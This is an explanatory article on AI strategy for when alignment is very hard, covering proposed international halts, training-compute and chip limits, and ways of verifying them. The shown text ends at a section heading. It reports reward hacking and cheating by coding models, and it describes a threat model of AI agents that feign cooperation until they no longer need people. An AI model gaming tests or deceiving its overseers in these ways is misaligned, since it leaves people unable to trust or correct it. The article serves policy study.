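# AI strategy if alignment is very hard or cannot be solved in time

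## What alignment pessimists believe and which strategies follow

Alignment means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. The companies working toward very powerful AI mostly plan to solve alignment as they go. Alignment pessimists expect this to fail because they think nobody will learn to align the most powerful systems before somebody can build them, or ever. So they look for other plans, which range from a worldwide agreement against further development to raising researchers' intelligence.

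Alignment pessimists worry most about systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence (often ASI) would be substantially better than people at all of them. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to reach goals. A system that is told to get someone to Lisbon by Friday, and then searches for flights, pays for one, and rebooks after a cancellation, is clearly an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about flights is hardly one. Pessimists particularly fear superintelligent agents because such a system could pursue a wrong goal more competently than people could oppose it.

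Small cases of misalignment are easy to find today. Developers train a coding model by letting it attempt many programming tasks and reinforcing whatever scores well, often measured by how many automatic tests the code passes. They want the model to learn to write working programs, but it can also score well by working out which answers the tests look for and writing those in directly. Training then reinforces this shortcut instead, which researchers call reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour when it reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), automated monitoring of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. The stakes were low because people were watching and could retrain the model.

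### Very hard, not in time, or never

People who sound equally pessimistic about alignment can believe quite different things. Some think the problem is solvable but very hard. *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents until it supports a safe design with high confidence, then testing the theory in small, low-risk steps and returning to the mathematics whenever a test fails. Its author expects this to work if people get to finish it. The main danger is that someone less careful builds a powerful unaligned system first, so the plan begins by stopping as much other work on AI capabilities as possible.

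Others claim that nobody will solve alignment in time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long associated with pessimism about alignment, judge that AI developers are not on track to solve the problem before they build the first superintelligence. This claim depends on how fast AI advances as well as on how hard alignment is, so it could be true even if alignment is only moderately hard, or false if alignment is very hard but AI progress stalls.

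A few writers go further and believe that aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle, so no amount of research would make one safe.

In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a simple model of why this difference matters. Every AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built, and a safety range, which covers every AI it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. If alignment is merely very hard, research can eventually extend the range to include superintelligence, and developers have to hold the frontier back until then. If the problem is time, the frontier is about to leave the range, and a halt keeps it in place while safety research catches up. Each extra year is then valuable, provided people use it for that research. If the range can never reach superintelligence,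 a ten-year halt merely delays the disaster by ten years, and only a lasting ban would help.

Carlsmith defines "victory" as avoiding loss of control of AI while still gaining the main benefits of superintelligence, and "costly non-failure" as avoiding loss of control by giving up some of those benefits. People who believe alignment will never be solved can hope only for costly non-failure, while those who believe it won't be solved in time can still hope for victory later.

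Nobody knows which belief is right, so strategy has to work with probabilities. In Carlsmith's scheme, we find the chance of avoiding disaster by multiplying the probability of each level of difficulty by the chance of coping with it, then adding the results. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that present efforts will suffice, a 40% chance that alignment needs thirty more years, and a 10% chance that it is impossible. Carrying on as now would give a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. A thirty-year halt would raise that to 90% if it held and people used it well. A permanent prohibition would raise it to 100%, but would give up superintelligence in the 90% of cases where people could eventually have had it safely. Carlsmith is troubled by approaches that amount to "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die." He is just as troubled by planning only for the worst case,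 and warns that it can lead to highly coercive global government.

### The core argument

Pessimists who doubt that alignment can be solved in time start from how AI is made. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, so engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. Researchers can sometimes find a feature in the weights that corresponds to a certain input or output, and switch it on. But Scher and colleagues say that nobody can tell with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training, and that nobody can edit the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Present methods therefore produce goals that nobody can read or set. The MIRI researchers add that easier problems also remain unsolved. Users can still craft inputs that get around a model's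 restrictions, and models exploit loopholes and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts.

That evidence shows that developers do not get exactly what they ask for, but not that a stronger system would want to remove people. For that further claim, pessimists argue that almost any goal that does not specifically include human survival would put people at risk. An agent with such a goal might remove people to stop them from building a competing AI, or kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

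The next premise is that nobody can correct the first failure with a superintelligence. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but this accident would leave people without the power to try again. Earlier tests may give no warning. *AI Alignment Metastrategy* describes AI agents that go along with human wishes because they know humans have power over them. People see good behaviour and gradually hand over the economy, until one day the agents no longer need to cooperate. Every test before that day measured only how the agents behave under human power. Tools that detect hidden motives inside a model could in theory show how the agents would behave without it. But according to the essay, it is unclear how anyone would know that the tools worked, because there is neither a theory of what to look for nor another reliable measure to check them against.

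The remaining premise is that AI capabilities are growing faster than our understanding of them. Scher and colleagues note that in about five years AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. They expect progress to speed up further once AI takes over AI research. If all these premises are right, somebody will build a superintelligence with goals nobody chose, nobody will be able to tell that it has them, and there will be no second attempt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concludes that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction.

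People can want a halt without being that sure. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. The MIRI researchers argue that a 10% chance is already unacceptable, since the nuclear industry guards strictly against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

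Optimists mainly reject the premise that understanding must fall behind. They argue that the AI that speeds up work on capabilities can speed up work on safety too. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it pursues automated research partly because it could help solve alignment, and that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. The wider plan is to advance in steps, aligning each new model and checking the result before moving on. This also weakens the premise about the first failure, because if each model is only a little stronger than the last, mistakes should show up while people can still fix them.

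*AI Alignment Metastrategy* gives three reasons to doubt the incremental plan: discoveries leak to less careful developers, nobody has a trustworthy way to do the alignment checks the plan depends on, and progress may come in jumps that make earlier techniques useless. The plan is also circular, because people have to trust the AI that does the safety research before they can rely on its results. One reader of the essay objected that the standard arguments for pessimism rest on intuition, that the opposite conclusions are just as easy to argue for, and that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is for systems built from deep networks. This describes the evidence fairly, since all of it comes from systems that people can still switch off. Carlsmith takes a middle position. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, but also thinks people should try very hard to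 use AI labour to make AI safer.

### The pace of AI at the end of 2026

How much time there is to solve alignment depends on how fast AI improves. METR tracks this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons roughly triple in a year if they double every seven months, and grow tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. Another year at the faster rate would raise the 27-hour horizon to about 270 hours, or nearly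 seven working weeks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

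AI's share of AI research matters even more, because it could change how fast AI improves. METR staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot fully check the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

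For AI progress to double, researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Software improvements in turn need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough final figure is ten times, while Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

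In their revised forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, they will probably build an AI in 2027 so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. The forecasters also say that companies are not on track to align such a system, and they call for a pause.

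Data from actual workplaces point to a slower pace. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, and calculated that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times higher than what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times higher than what Google sees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

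These findings make 2027 look less certain, but they do not support a forecast of decades, which is how long Scher and colleagues think safety might take. If they are right, there is too little time even if AI development takes several times longer than forecast. The slower pace could still leave enough time if alignment needs only a few more years of work.

### The routes

Pessimists have proposed five main routes:

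- A halt is a worldwide stop to advancing general AI capabilities, lasting until stated conditions are met. It follows most directly from "not in time", and Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement for one.
- A permanent prohibition bans superintelligence with no condition under which the ban would lapse. This is where "never" leads.
- Narrow or goal-free AI takes the place of general agents. Developers would build systems for a single domain, such as protein structure, or systems that predict and explain without pursuing aims of their own. This sidesteps the alignment of superintelligent agents, so it can appeal to all three kinds of pessimist.
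- Human intelligence enhancement would raise people's cognitive ability by biological or technical means, so that more capable researchers could take over the problem. It suits those who think alignment is solvable but too hard for people as they are. It would probably need a halt first, and Carlsmith understands MIRI's leadership to favour that order.
- A pivotal act is a single action, carried out with a limited AI, large enough to end the period in which anyone might build a lethal one. It figured in MIRI's earlier strategy, and it does not depend on governments reaching an agreement.

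## The terms of an international halt

The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles commit member states not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone within their borders from doing so. Because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce superintelligence, members also give up very large training runs, unmonitored collections of AI chips, and research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. People could keep using existing AI.

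The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because it would be unsafe to wait for proof that an AI has this ability, the draft includes a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, whatever the project's stated purpose.

### The coalition

The United States and China would lead the halt because neither can stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus. They would encourage other states to join by offering security and access to chips for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions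 if that failed. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without signing, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and update the definitions. Its director could change the limits immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Requiring consensus makes the arrangement easier for both powers to accept, but it also lets either of them block a tighter limit, and the limits would need frequent tightening if AI methods kept improving.

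### Limits on training

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. The agreement bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from on-site US and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² need no permission. The Technical Body can exempt safe projects, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even above the upper limit.

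A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is any training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of data. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall the published weights, but they can try to stop people from improving those models much further.

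The upper limit is deliberately below the 2025 frontier. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit FLOP, which can be calculated in advance. They call their numbers guesses and want them low because a limit that is too high could be fatal.

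### Limits on chips

A FLOP limit can't be enforced if developers can hide their chips. The agreement counts chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip for AI data centres. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must go into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same building or work together over a network. Owners keep their chips and may still run existing models on them.

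The number 16 follows from how long a small cluster would need to break the training limits. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in the coarser 8-bit format, FP8. If half of the FP8 capacity does useful work, each chip delivers about 989 trillion FLOP a second, and 16 chips deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the cluster performs roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year and would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

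A hidden run that takes two years is impractical, but the other limits can be reached much sooner. The same 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, so someone could break the post-training ban on hardware that nobody monitors.

Larger clusters could break the limits much sooner, so Scher and colleagues would register them first:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
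|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

This timetable conflicts with the agreement's text, which gives states 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 chips. The difference matters because a cluster of 90 chips could finish a forbidden run in about 130 days.

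Members would also track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and shut down any production that inspectors could not monitor. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Members would normally refuse to export AI chips, or equipment for making them, to countries outside the agreement. The Council could also cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

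A stricter agreement would destroy the chips. A country attempting a breakout (racing to build forbidden AI before others can respond) would then have to rebuild an industry, which might take a decade or more. With the chips intact, a government that seized a site with 100,000 of them could pass the upper limit in under three hours. Building a superintelligence might take far more computing than that, but other states would still have little time to react. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and fast enforcement.

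### Limits on research

Even with every chip under control, AI could still improve through better algorithms and data. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ after *n* years. This reaches 10²² when 3ⁿ = 100, so *n* = ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. By then, 16 unmonitored chips could produce in a week a model that would take them two years today.

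Governments could lower the thresholds to match, but the largest permitted cluster would also have to shrink. It would fall from 16 chips to fewer than two after two years, and to a single H100 after about two and a half. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would reach ordinary home computers after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

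The terms restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered small clusters, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The Technical Body classifies this research as either controlled, which may continue under monitoring, or prohibited, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on applications such as drug discovery stays legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

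The restrictions also guard against sudden jumps in progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A new approach to AI might need few specialised chips, which would defeat the rest of the agreement.

Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it. No court has settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb. Scientists have also restricted their own research, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

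AI research may be harder to restrict, partly because so much progress comes from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of only 3.7. The agreement's definition of AI methods includes data curation and generation. But many people collect and filter text for other reasons, so a ban on this work would be harder to define narrowly than a ban on new training algorithms.

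Patel and Han's results also suggest that the threefold rate may be too high for small training runs. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. The fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would then take about seven years. However, Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little in small runs and more in large ones. This favours a halt, because a cap on large runs would deny developers part of the benefit of such innovations even if they already knew about them.

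### Enforcement and withdrawal

When one member suspects another of a violation, the accused state has five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort against a project heading for superintelligence, any member may sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

A state that attacks must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and must not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack, but the attacking state does not need its permission first. This avoids a veto when there may be little time. The drawback is that each state judges the evidence for itself.

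A state can withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and after leaving it can still be attacked if it starts building forbidden AI. Withdrawing therefore does not free a country to develop AI if the others are willing to enforce the terms. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcement is difficult in practice. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

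### How the halt would begin and end

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving the problems they take on and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

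The accompanying paper suggests these conditions, but the articles themselves only specify how to amend the agreement. Amendments need consensus on the Council, so either the US or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely. The main condition is also hard to meet during the halt. Researchers could build their record on existing models and any new ones the training limits allow, but they would still have to convince people that the same methods work on systems nobody has been allowed to build.

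The authors do not expect governments to sign all this at once, and outline one possible path. The US and China would begin by promising not to strike first at critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks, and by tracking chips. They would then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems, and announce large training runs in advance. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The halt would start only at the fourth stage, and the last two stages would be for solving the remaining problems and then building superintelligence safely.

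This path is in tension with the paper's case against waiting, which is that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. AI would keep advancing during the first three stages. Each year of preparation would also let developers train more capable systems with 10²⁴ FLOP, so the thresholds would have to be lower by the time the halt began.

### Two earlier drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. To account for algorithmic progress, the draft requires the thresholds to be reviewed at least once a year and lowered as needed, but it does not restrict research. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the upper limit would have to drop to 10²¹ after a little over six years. The draft leaves creating an enforcement agency to later negotiations.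 It is stricter than the MIRI agreement in that it bans possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. Read literally, this ban would take GPT-4 and its successors out of service.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits as the MIRI agreement and the same threshold of 16 H100s. It differs mainly in who makes decisions. A new global agency would answer to a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council would settle most questions by majority, so the US or China could be outvoted. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could go ahead if the agency had neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. The MIRI agreement requires explicit approval from both the US and China, and adds the list of approved techniques.

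### Whether the thresholds still work in late 2026

Scher and colleagues believed their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that further advances could weaken it. New evidence on the speed of those advances comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

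The effect on a compute threshold depends on why the loss fell. The agreement would stop larger training runs, which reduce loss, but better algorithms and data also reduce it and let developers do more within any fixed limit. OpenAI's loss figures do not separate these causes, so nobody can simply multiply the threefold yearly rate by seven.

The acceleration may also be temporary. On LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed this and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

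Even a much smaller acceleration would matter. Cotra's model of AI progress, described earlier, puts the recent speed-up in software at two to three times. If the computing needed had been falling threefold a year, it would then fall nine- to 27-fold, and the step from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take 1.4 to 2.1 years instead of 4.2. These rates assume that companies can keep doing research, so they should slow sharply once a halt is in force and matter mainly before it starts. A limit that looked cautious in November 2025 would allow considerably more capable models if governments first applied it in 2027.

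Pretraining accounts for only part of a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had nearly equal pretraining losses, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. These findings support the agreement's separate limit on post-training. But the limit applies to each run, so negotiators would have to decide whether several smaller runs on one model count together.

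Pachocki proposes using perplexity as a shared measure for limits. Labs would agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would not weaken as algorithms improve, because perplexity measures the result of pretraining instead of the computing used. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that this would give developers a reason to push harder on that stage. Companies also divide text into units in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

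Perplexity would work better as a supplement to FLOP than as a replacement. Inspectors can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and the hours they run, but they need the model itself to measure perplexity. The Technical Body already receives copies of models from monitored training runs under the agreement, so it could test all of them on the same text and lower the FLOP limits when the results improved.

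### When running a model becomes dangerous

The larger gap in the 2025 design is inference, which means running a trained model. The agreement limits training but mostly leaves inference alone, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They said governments would have to control inference too once AI could substantially automate AI research. Otherwise people could use permitted models to find better algorithms, which would make up for the limits on hardware.

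AI has since come much closer to that point, and METR tentatively credits it with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled how much individual researchers there get done. Agents still fail most of the complex coding tasks on OpenAI's own systems, so they have not replaced human researchers. But "substantially automate" is a lower bar than replacement, and a halt agreed now would probably need inference controls from the start.

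Those controls would be harder to apply than limits on training. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors can prevent it by fitting slow network cables. But slow cables cannot stop a model from designing a better training method while it appears to be serving customers. To catch that, inspectors would have to examine what people ask the model and what it produces. AI companies already screen for some dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they miss.

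Models with public weights are a bigger problem, since anyone can run them on 16 unmonitored H100s. The research restrictions also assume that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If a downloadable model had those skills, tracking those people would no longer be enough.

The agreement's one forceful remedy is to require owners to switch off chips in a monitored facility when inspectors cannot confirm that the chips are doing only permitted work. Governments could extend that rule to inference and shut down the most capable models until someone found a reliable way to monitor their use. That would end some of the AI services the agreement was designed to preserve, and it would not stop the copies already running on small private clusters.

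## Detecting violations and keeping states in the agreement

If the United States and China signed a halt, each would still worry that the other was secretly training AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into finding the AI chips that already exist, tracking new ones as factories make them, and making sure that chips at monitored sites do only permitted work. It reviews eight proposals and finds that most of the attention has gone to monitored sites, although hidden chips are the harder problem.

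### Finding hidden data centres

States would start by declaring their chips, and inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not always show where it is. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

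Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment, but smaller sites look increasingly ordinary:

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are odd on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

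In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But inspectors need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip cluster.

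Both methods exist today, but satellites reliably detect only clusters about 600 times larger than the MIRI agreement's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in under two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state actively concealing a site could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their estimates come from public research, though, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

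### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Inspectors could therefore count everything that leaves these sites.

Chips are harder to track once they enter the market. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at each step. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than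 two million chips from TSMC. Unlike export controls, a halt would have China's formal cooperation, but a government planning to cheat could still use smugglers and front companies.

Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends this method, backed by physical inspections when a chip appears to have moved. CSET's researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than signals did, but they warn that the method has significant shortcomings.

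One weakness is that each chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, and someone who extracts the key can answer for the chip from another place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

No law yet requires these checks. The Chip Security Act, a US bill still before Congress in November 2026, would require them for exported chips. The draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would also accept on-site audits or, in some cases, a company's own certification. The semiconductor industry's association calls the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom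 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Checking what known chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could almost immediately visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras. The agreement already requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify, so the hard part is letting people use existing models while ruling out forbidden training.

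One approach resembles financial auditing. The chips' owner logs every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to check that they get the same results. Power meters and other sensors help estimate the chips' total work, which should match the log. A cheater could invent jobs that pass the test, and researchers are still working out how to detect this. Inspectors would also need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak their secrets.

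The slow cables mentioned earlier hinder training because groups of chips must constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, while a group that only runs a model mostly receives and sends text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They think minor changes to existing technology would be enough to build this. But 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about three months, and 10²³ FLOP, the limit for post-training, in about nine days. To enforce limits this low, inspectors would also have to watch what happens inside each group. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this approach further.

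Inspectors could instead attach devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

Chips that record their own activity would give inspectors the most detail. Each chip would sign a certificate showing which program and data it had used. It could also slow down unless it regularly received a new licence, which would make chips less useful to a government that expelled the inspectors and seized a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that many AI chips already have early versions of the necessary security features, but probably not ones that could withstand a state with physical access to them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified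 Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so fixing one could mean replacing millions of chips.

Baker and colleagues would combine on-chip records, network devices and sensors with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Each method should be able to expose a violation by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. But they designed the system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which are much easier to detect than the small clusters in the MIRI agreement. They also expect determined states to get around the technical methods until research on those methods advances considerably.

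Researchers disagree about how soon an international AI agreement could be verified. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that inspectors could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspections of whole AI labs already make an international slowdown technically possible, and that only political will is missing. Such inspections may work for known labs, but they would not reveal secret ones.

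### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

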